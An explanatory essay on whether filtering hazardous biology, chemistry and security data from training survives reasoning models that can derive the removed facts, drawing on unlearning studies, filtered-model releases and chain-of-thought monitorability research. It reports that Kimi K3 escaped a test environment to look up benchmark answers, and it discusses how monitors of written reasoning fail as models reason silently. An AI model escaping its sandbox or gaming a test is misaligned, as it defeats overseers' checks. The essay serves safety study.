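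In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 118 problems from six scientific disciplines. They first gave 14 models only a description of each problem's variables and asked for the published formula. Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all the models, and 46 by none. This check is useful before any derivation test because it shows which answers a model can recall.

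The researchers then altered the published laws, for example by adding a term to a law of earthquake ground motion. The models had to discover the altered law by running simulated experiments. They scored 50% for finding only the published form and 100% for finding the complete altered law. GPT-6 averaged 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59%, while 11 of the 14 models averaged 52% or less. An average near 50% could come from reciting published laws or from a mixture of complete successes and failures.

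Passing a changed-premise test shows that a model can reason from the premises it receives. It doesn't show how the model reached its original answer, because a model can have memorized the boiling point of 1-heptanol and also be able to estimate it. Failing suggests that the model recited its original answer, although a model might also fail because it has learned the actual boiling point of 1-octanol, 195 °C, and ignores the new premise.

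### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Deleting a step from a chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes is a weak test, because the model may still know the deleted fact and use it without stating it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the information from the weights. After a model wrote a chain of thought, they split it into sentences and made the model unlearn one sentence at a time. They then asked the question again without a chain of thought.

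The experiment covered four small models and four multiple-choice datasets. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22–71% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the written text did. The models gave the same answers as before to about 95–99% of other questions from the same dataset, so unlearning had not simply damaged them.

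These percentages are a lower limit on how often the written steps reflect what the model relies on, because an answer may stay the same if the unlearning fails or the model knows another way to reach it. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step.

To apply this to a filtered model, researchers could make it unlearn the boiling point of 1-octanol and see whether its answer for 1-heptanol changes. If it does, the model may have been deriving the second from the first. But the unlearning could also damage a stored figure for 1-heptanol, and testing the model on unrelated questions wouldn't reveal that.

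In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (June 2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They tested three reasoning models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence.

Confidence usually jumped after a single sentence and then stayed high. Depending on the dataset, Google's Gemma 4 reached this point after 13–23% of its chain of thought on average, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work afterward, but this had little effect on the answer.

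The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is biased towards a higher figure for the later changes, because the correct earlier steps were still in the model's context. The researchers kept only problems on which the chain of thought greatly increased the model's confidence, so the results don't show how often a model has the answer before it starts writing.

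The point at which a model settles on an answer can still help distinguish derivation from recall. If it settles on 176 °C before it mentions any other alcohol, the interpolation it writes afterwards is probably a justification. If it settles on the figure just after writing down the values for 1-hexanol and 1-octanol, derivation is more likely. But writing those values might instead have helped it recall a stored figure, just as writing an algorithm's name seemed to help the models in Zhao and colleagues' study recall the algorithm. Tests of written steps will also become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

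### Looking for knowledge in the activations

A model's internal activity might reveal stored knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, November 2026) compares a model's activity on a question about, for example, Harry Potter with its activity on the same question without the identifying names. The difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with Harry Potter. Across many such questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

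All nine of their measures distinguished Harry Potter from invented authors in ten models. This contrast is easy because Harry Potter is among the most widely discussed subjects in the training data and the invented authors are absent from it. A filtered subject would usually fall in between.

The measures did less well after unlearning. The researchers used several methods to recover the unlearned knowledge and checked whether the amount of scatter predicted how much they recovered. The significant correlations were only about 0.5 in size, and more scatter went with less recovery under one method but more recovery under two others. An auditor who saw a scattered pattern therefore couldn't conclude that the knowledge was gone.

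Peleg and colleagues say the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on data that provably excluded the subject. Even with that comparison, a coherent pattern might not prove recall, because a model that can infer much about 1-heptanol from other alcohols might also show one.

### Removing a result and everything that leads to it

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a more direct test of derivation but reports no experiments. Researchers would choose a result and make a model unlearn it together with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to it. They would then give the model permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker or a hidden set of software tests would check whether it had succeeded.

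The proposal requires researchers to decide how much to remove, which is difficult. A theorem follows from its axioms, so removing everything that implies it would make derivation impossible, while removing only the last step may make derivation trivial. For example, a model can easily estimate the boiling point of 1-heptanol if its training data still includes those of 1-hexanol and 1-octanol, but it may have no way to do so if the whole alcohol series is removed. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers say exactly what they left in.

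Zhao and colleagues tried a version of the proposal on their 20 algorithms, but they made the models unlearn answers to questions about each algorithm rather than everything that leads to it. One of the 20 was Yang's own example, the Knuth-Morris-Pratt method for finding a string of characters in a text. None of the three models recovered this method without a hint.

Some of the successes may have come from leftover memory. After unlearning, on average 90–96% of the models' responses to test questions about the algorithms revealed nothing about them. For Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the figure was only 72–82%, the lowest of any algorithm in all three models. The two reasoning models then "reinvented" it in 56% and 88% of attempts. Leftover memory is a less likely explanation for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. None of one model's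 test responses revealed anything about it, but the model still recovered it in 96% of attempts.

Yang suggests several ways to check that the removal was complete, including paraphrased and indirect questions, probes of the model's internal activity, and light fine-tuning to see whether the knowledge quickly returns. These checks can find surviving knowledge but can't prove that none remains. Even if a model fails all 100 randomly chosen questions about the removed material, about 3% of that material could still be intact, and a single surviving intermediate result might make the derivation easy.

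## What have tests of reasoning models trained on filtered data found?

No published study appears to have measured how much of a filtered subject a model can recover by reasoning for longer. Some developers have removed hazardous text from the training data of reasoning models they later released, and those models can still be strong in the filtered subjects. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, solves 81% of the tasks in its developer's hacking test. But several things besides reasoning could explain such results, and no developer has published a comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

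### Four scores instead of two

The comparison needs two models that differ only in whether a filter removed the subject from their data. Both would get the same reasoning training, with the subject removed from that data as well. Each model would then answer the same questions twice, once with a short chain of thought and once with a long one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

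| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 60% | 75% |
| Filtered model | 30% | 55% |
| Gap | 30 points | 20 points |

Recovery is the amount by which the gap narrows as reasoning grows:

recovery = (gap with short reasoning) − (gap with long reasoning)

Reasoning narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models by 10 points, a third of its original size. The filtered model improved by 25 points, but the unfiltered model, which had no missing text to make up for, also improved by 15. Someone who tested only the filtered model would probably greatly overestimate how much reasoning had recovered.

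Recovery could also be negative, meaning that reasoning widens the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that reasoning helped most when a model already had the information, and an unfiltered model has more facts to combine. If longer reasoning raised the unfiltered model's score from 60% to 80% and the filtered model's from 30% to 40%, the gap would grow from 30 to 40 points.

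The gap can narrow mostly because the unfiltered model is close to a perfect score and has little room to improve. Suppose longer reasoning raises its score from 90% to 95% and the filtered model's from 60% to 75%. The gap again falls from 30 points to 20. Comparing the models' odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, distinguishes this case from the first example. There, the unfiltered model's odds are 3.5 times the filtered model's with short reasoning and 2.5 times with long reasoning. Here, the ratio goes from 6 to 6.3, so by that measure the filtered model has not caught up.

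The test also needs many questions, because recovery combines the random error of four scores. With the 868 harder WMDP-Bio questions and the scores in the table, a recovery of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points if all the answers were independent.

Researchers could also measure how much more reasoning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one, much as Rathi and Radford estimated how much more training computation it would need. If the unfiltered model reaches 50% with 500 reasoning tokens and the filtered model needs 8,000, the filter has increased the reasoning required by a factor of 16. If the filtered model levels off at 45%, more reasoning won't get it to 50%.

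The question was still open in August 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unanswered questions whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter, and whether larger models that learn more from each example need more filtering.

Nobody appears to have published a version of the *Deep Ignorance* models with reasoning training, so the tests of small filtered models cover only the left-hand column of the table.

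### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the company's statement that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. In the statement, OpenAI doesn't say how much text the filters removed.

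OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous somebody else could make it. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning and let the model browse the web. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

This was reassuring about the release, but it is weak evidence against filtering. Some have read it as a negative result because a model with filtered data ended up roughly level with its open rivals. However, the models also differed in size, training and general ability, and OpenAI did not release an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. Suppose an unfiltered version would have scored 70% on a biology test, the filter cut this to 50%, and a rival scored 48%. The filtered model would look slightly better than its rival,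 even though filtering had lowered its score by 20 points.

Whatever biology the fine-tuned model could do may have come from several sources. The model could look things up in its browser, and the extra training may have taught it some of what the filter removed. It may also have learned facts from documents the filter missed, or derived them from ordinary biology. Testing it without the browser would show how much the browser contributed, but not whether the model had derived a fact or learned it from a document the filter missed.

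Anyone can run half of the four-way comparison on gpt-oss, because its weights are public and users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They would need to check whether the model was guessing, since Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that the smaller gpt-oss model guessed far more often at high effort.

### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 is a less certain case because Anthropic has published little about what it filtered. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but adopted the protections as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out, according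 to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. Anthropic mentions that it did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers, and was more skilled with tools and long tasks. Some outside testers said that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

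Anthropic reportedly removed some CBRN material from the model's training data in the hope of keeping the model below the threshold. If so, the filtering did not provide enough assurance that it was below. But in the description of the training data published with the model, Anthropic mentions only general cleaning and filtering, including removing duplicates and using classifiers, and doesn't say what the classifiers were meant to detect. It is also unclear whether Anthropic used the method from its published filtering experiment.

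Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time as Opus 4, improved only modestly on the CBRN tests, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary protections. The company describes the two models' training data together. If both models' data went through the same filter, something else must explain why Opus 4 did so much better. Opus 4 may have learned more from the remaining text, reasoned better from it, or used tools better, but Anthropic's results don't show which.

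General skill is a plausible explanation, given the kind of help Anthropic worries about. Anthropic says that making such weapons takes both knowledge and skill and often goes wrong, and that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping through repeated interactions over a long period. Its protections are therefore not mainly meant to stop users from getting single, commonly available facts. A filter that removes such facts could lower a model's quiz score without removing its ability to plan a project or work out why an experiment failed. For Opus 4, that ability and its use of tools could matter at least as much as deriving missing facts.

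Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about the weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' capabilities in these areas. Broader filters had mixed results, and making them work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. It can do this because it keeps the model's weights private.

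This is the most direct statement from a leading developer that filtering fell short, but it is hard to assess without numbers. Wei did not say how large the models were, how the filters worked or whether the tests resembled a textbook quiz or a long project, and those details could change the conclusion. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers responded that their team had replaced the removed documents with extra general biology, which prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Without such replacements, filtering might appear to damage harmless knowledge more than it has to. Wei also did not say whether the models recovered filtered facts by reasoning or had learned enough from ordinary science to remain useful.

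### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best matched comparison comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it gave them more training. It removed security-related data to limit this, and also trained a version without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on the company's own test:

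| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still kept 83% of the improvement over K3. The removal placed K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's open model instead of just above it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

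The scoring may make the difference look smaller than it is. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the removal would have cut a single attempt's success rate from about 54% to about 43%.

Moonshot may have filtered only the data it used after pretraining. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot removed the data from "the training corpus" and the reinforcement learning environments, which could suggest a pretraining filter. Maier reports more specifically that Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security content in its mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers continue training on selected text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the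 model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on post-training. The two models also appear to be the same size, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number Maier gives for K3.

So K3.1 Pro probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and there is no public sign that Moonshot filtered the pretraining data. The 81% therefore shows that removing security data late in training had a limited effect on a model that already had some security knowledge. It isn't evidence that a reasoning model overcame a pretraining filter.

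Leftover knowledge is an obvious explanation for part of the released model's skill, since K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, K3 could have gained security knowledge from Fable as well as from its own documents.

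General programming skill probably explains much of the rest. If the rise from 33.3% to 90.5% had come only from the two sources Moonshot identified, removing them thoroughly should have returned the score to about 33.3%. It stayed at 81.0%, so either Moonshot failed to remove much of that material or the model improved mostly through ordinary coding practice, which Moonshot kept.

Some of the successes may well involve derivation. The test used recently disclosed flaws, so the model is unlikely to have memorised complete solutions to many of them and had to work something out from the program's source code and a short hint. But it could have done that with security knowledge it already had. Tools may also have helped, because an agent that can run programs learns from each failed attempt. An agent might even find a way to look up the answer. Constantin notes that K3 had escaped from a test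 environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online.

Maier reports that Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at maximum reasoning effort in its published tests. If that includes the hacking test, the company already has the high-effort half of the four-way comparison for data removed late in training. It could get the other half by running the same two versions at low effort, with no new training. Outsiders can't do this because Moonshot released only one of the versions.

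### Hacking and biology

A filter may be easier to overcome in cybersecurity than in biology because a model can recover much of the missing information by running code. A model that has never read about division by zero can still discover, by trying it, that it crashes a simple calculator program. Reinforcement learning can reward such discoveries automatically, whereas obtaining a missing biological measurement usually requires a laboratory experiment.

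The changes from K3 to K3.1 Pro are roughly what this would predict. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis:

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% | 88% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer) | 13% | 67% | 62% |
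| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% | 5% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23% | 25% | 3% |

The model improved greatly at tasks where an agent can act, see what happens and try again. These included security tasks, even though Moonshot had removed security data. It improved much less on difficult science questions. None of these tests covers only biology, but the results suggest that a large increase in reinforcement learning improves some abilities far more than others.

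SciCode complicates this explanation. K3.1 Pro barely improved on it, even though it is also a programming test with answers that software can check. This may be because scientific programming depends on knowing the science, which practice at ordinary coding doesn't teach, or because the model's training included few problems of this kind. An automatic check helps only if the model has practised on similar tasks or can use the check while it works.

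How much the filtered knowledge overlaps with permitted knowledge also matters. Developers want a coding model to understand how programs fail so that it can debug them, but the same understanding helps an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the research so far that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it removes a niche topic. Security is a narrow part of programming, and no company that sells a coding model will filter out all of programming.

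Wei's account of Anthropic's experiments suggests that biology has the same difficulty when the filter is narrow. But some of the practical details come from biological experiments, which a model can't easily replace by running code.

The Kimi results are only indirect evidence for this contrast, since Moonshot removed the security data late and did not report a matching test for biology. A fairer test would remove both subjects from the start of training and compare how well models recover each. Roland and colleagues have already trained small models without virology or cybersecurity text. Researchers could start by giving those models and their unfiltered counterpart the same reasoning training, although at 800 million parameters they may be too weak to derive much in either subject.

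## Is it worth making hazardous knowledge more costly to derive?

A filter can be useful even if a model could eventually work out what was removed, as long as it makes the derivation slower, less reliable or dependent on experiments that the user can't run. The benefit depends partly on where the model runs, because a company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers but not how they use one they have downloaded.

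### What a derivation costs

Working out a missing fact can take computing, expert judgement and experiments. Suppose a filter has removed the best recipe for an ester, and general chemistry leaves 64 equally likely candidates. A chemist who tries them in turn might find the right one on the first test or the last. The average is

(1 + 2 + … + 64) ÷ 64 = 32.5 tests

Suppose each test costs $200, the model's reasoning costs $10, and the chemist spends 10 hours, at $100 an hour, choosing tests and interpreting results. The expected total cost is $7,510, of which $6,500 is for tests. If the reasoning becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by $9.

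Cheaper reasoning saves the user more money if they buy more of it and the extra reasoning shortens the list of candidates. With eight candidates instead of 64, the chemist would need 4.5 tests on average, which would cost $900. But the model can only shorten the list using facts it still has, and each additional bit of information that a filter removes doubles the list's length.

The number of tests needed rises much faster when several facts are missing and the chemist can't check them separately. Suppose a synthesis has two steps with 64 candidate recipes each. If the chemist can check the first step before starting the second, finding both recipes takes 65 tests on average. If the chemist can only tell from the final product whether both steps worked, there are 4,096 combinations to search, which takes 2,048.5 tests on average.

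Expert judgement matters because a failed test doesn't always mean the recipe is wrong. If poor technique spoils the right recipe one time in five, a novice who tries each of the 64 candidates once has a 20% chance of missing it, and then won't know which to repeat. A model that is good at diagnosing failed experiments can supply some of this judgement. The need for human expertise will therefore probably fall as models improve, even if the filter works perfectly.

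Someone who can run only 10 tests has about a 16% chance of finding the right recipe among the 64. An automated laboratory could test them all in an afternoon. Filtering therefore most hinders people with little money, skill or equipment.

### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering

In early 2026, Jerry Wei posted on X about why Anthropic doesn't rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that narrow filters have little effect and broad ones weaken models' scientific abilities, and he worried about models doing their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering for this, but the filtering didn't give it enough assurance against misuse. He still granted that filtering is appealing because if a model knows little about a dangerous topic, its developer needn't worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights.

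Wei limited his conclusion to these weapons. He didn't rule out filtering material on subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how to control AI systems.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter, and whether it had tried to repair the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary science with extra training on safe text. He also asked whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

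Outsiders rarely get such details. Stella Biderman, another author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Cost is a less convincing excuse, since one commenter on the exchange estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, about the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, costs around $20,000.

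Another commenter asked how Wei's account fitted with Anthropic's 2025 experiment, which had seemed encouraging. The two can be reconciled. The experiment's 33% reduction was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points on a quiz, which could reasonably count as small. Anthropic also wanted assurance that a model would stay below a fixed danger threshold, and a filter can fail to provide this while still making the model less helpful. Wei's account is therefore good evidence against relying on filtering alone, but weaker evidence against using it to make hazardous knowledge harder to derive.

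O'Brien also suggested a way to lose less scientific knowledge. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get a version with limited knowledge of the filtered subjects, perhaps up to the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other version further on the removed text and give it only to registered users, such as biologists. Retraining a filtered model takes little compute, which is a weakness when anyone can download the model but an advantage here, because the second version doesn't need its own pretraining run.

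This proposal addresses Wei's worry about lost science better than it addresses his finding that narrow filters do little. The public version would still need a broad filter, so most scientists would have to register to get full use of the model. Anyone who stole the registered version's weights would also get everything the filter had removed.

### Can better models infer the missing parts?

Commenters on the exchange disagreed about whether filtering will make less difference as models improve. One thought it might, because a model that generalises better can infer the missing parts from what it knows. Another replied that there was seemingly no evidence for this, and a third objected that a good argument is a kind of evidence.

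There is some evidence that models can work out things their training data doesn't state. They have inferred a hidden city from its distances to other cities, and grammatical constructions from related sentences. But these patterns were harmless and regular, and nobody appears to have measured how well large models can infer a science that was filtered from their pretraining data. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how the effect of filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. He hoped they could do so in 2026, perhaps in the second half.

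Another argument was that people invented every dangerous technology that exists, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle reinvent them from first principles. The history supports this less than it seems to, because the inventors could run experiments and didn't have to find the answers by thought alone.

Another commenter guessed that a chain of thought would have disproportionate trouble inventing something if the whole pattern was missing from what the model had learned. Some evidence supports this. Protein models didn't readily work out missing families of viruses from the remaining ones, and small reasoning models never reinvented any of the six hardest algorithms they had unlearned. These results show that missing knowledge can be hard to derive now, but not how long it will stay hard, since larger models may do better.

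Another objection, from a reader of the original *Deep Ignorance* announcement, is that a model would reconstruct removed knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer couldn't prevent the reconstruction without also removing those abilities. This is a good reason not to expect a filter to remove the ability to reason. But a derivation also needs premises, and a filter can remove some of those without removing the ability.

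### Would a better safeguard make filtering redundant?

Another argument in the same discussion assumes a perfect filter, which leaves the model with no dangerous knowledge and no other weaknesses. The model could still find the knowledge with a search tool or work it out from what it finds. To prevent this, a developer would have to train the model not to do so or monitor it while it runs. But a safeguard that could do this, the argument goes, would also stop an unfiltered model, so the filter would be unnecessary.

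This works only if the other safeguard hardly ever fails. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which covers the classifiers Wei prefers, Anthropic says its protections make its models much less likely to help with dangerous requests, but acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

Suppose users make 1,000 dangerous requests and a classifier blocks 950. A model trained on unfiltered data might help with all 50 that get through. If a model trained on filtered data can help with only 30% of them, it helps with 15. Filtering the data adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the classifier. For example, if the classifier mostly misses indirect questions that a model can answer from general science, the model trained on filtered data might still help with 40 of the 50.

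Filtering the pretraining data might also let a developer make the classifier less strict, so that it blocks fewer legitimate chemistry questions. But a developer with a very good classifier may reasonably decide that the small remaining benefit of a broad filter doesn't justify the scientific knowledge the model would lose. The argument that filtering is redundant is therefore fairly persuasive for a closed model with strong monitoring. It fails for a downloadable model, because users can run the weights without the classifier and can train away many of the restrictions built into them.

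### Closed and downloadable models

A company that keeps its weights private can add other safeguards to a filter. If it learns of a way to obtain a filtered fact, it can update its classifier or suspend the accounts involved.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't do any of this or take the model back. Filtering still limits what the model learned in pretraining, but users can get around that by supplying the missing documents in the prompt or by retraining the model. Supplying the documents nearly closed the gap in the open-book test, and retraining may cost less than $100 in computing for users who have the data.

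Retraining also has to happen only once. If somebody restores the missing knowledge and publishes the new weights, everyone else can download them for free. The protection therefore depends on how hard retraining is for the most capable person willing to share the result, who may find it far easier than a typical user would. With a closed model, each user has to get past the safeguards separately, although a recipe that one of them has derived and tested can still spread.

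A filter also can't make hazardous knowledge harder to get than it is from the easiest alternative source. For example, someone who wanted help with hacking could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering one open model is much more useful if its rivals are weaker or have similar filters.

O'Brien later became less optimistic about filtering for open models. In 2025, he and his coauthors played down the danger that users would supply the missing documents themselves. O'Brien (2026) attributes this to thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, but says he still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock. A model could likewise help people apply documents they could have read on their own.

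O'Brien now calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't keep working as models improve, and he worries that his paper was too optimistic. In his view, a robust solution would stop a model from learning the hazardous subject or reasoning about it when a user supplies the material. He says this needs new science and can't be achieved just by scaling up known techniques.

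Filtering is therefore a way to gain time. How much time is unclear, since it depends on how quickly models get better at inferring what was removed and how easily people can obtain the missing data. The delay is most valuable if developers use it to find safeguards that still work after a model is retrained.

### Reasoning where monitors can see it

Filtering might also make hazardous requests easier to detect. One forum commenter suggested that if a filter removes the documents that state a fact and leaves only scattered hints, a model may have to combine them in its chain of thought, which a monitor can read. An unfiltered model could recall the fact and answer immediately.

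There was good reason to expect this from earlier models, which usually couldn't combine two separately learned facts without writing down the intermediate step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called models that "think" in human language a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile.

A long derivation gives a monitor many chances to catch it. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each of 20 steps, it will catch the derivation 88% of the time. In practice the chances are probably not independent, because every step may look like ordinary chemistry. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a monitor can miss what matters even when the model has to write down its reasoning.

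Models also need to write down less and less of their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. This task length had doubled roughly every year since 2019 and would reach about seven minutes by 2028 if the trend continued.

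GPT-6 Astra passed that mark in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15–40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it fails. The researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them all. Without these, the same calculation on short-answer questions gave 2.5 hours instead of 19 minutes.

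The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without writing out steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models the institute had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

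A person can estimate the boiling point of 1-heptanol from those of neighbouring alcohols in seconds, so a model like Astra could probably do it without writing out its reasoning. Astra answered 89% of the advanced science questions in GPQA-Diamond without visible reasoning, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Models may therefore already be able to make short derivations from familiar science while writing little reasoning for a monitor to read.

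Better pretraining seems to be one cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI linked the ability to reason without a chain of thought to lower perplexity in the base model, which means it predicts text better. They also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability, and they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

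Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures for OpenAI's models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. OpenAI measured this on its own computer code, so the speed-up may be smaller for scientific text. If it is similar, filtering could lose value, because a model that predicts scientific text better may infer more of the missing facts and need fewer written steps to do so.

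These measurements show how much reasoning models can do silently, not how much they do silently in practice. Ward and colleagues note that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A derivation with hundreds of steps would probably still take more than 40 minutes of human work. Experiments also leave traces, since a model has to ask the user or a laboratory to run them.

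When a user seeks a filtered fact, the answer must also appear in the model's output, where a classifier can check it regardless of how the model reached it. Losing visible reasoning therefore matters less for catching this kind of misuse than for detecting a model that pursues its own aims. After Astra's release, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak said that reading the chain of thought has "no good substitute now" for detecting such models, The Stack reports.

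Even where a filter forces a model to reason in writing, someone has to read that reasoning to catch misuse. A developer can do this for a closed model, which already has other protections, but not for a model running on a user's own computer.
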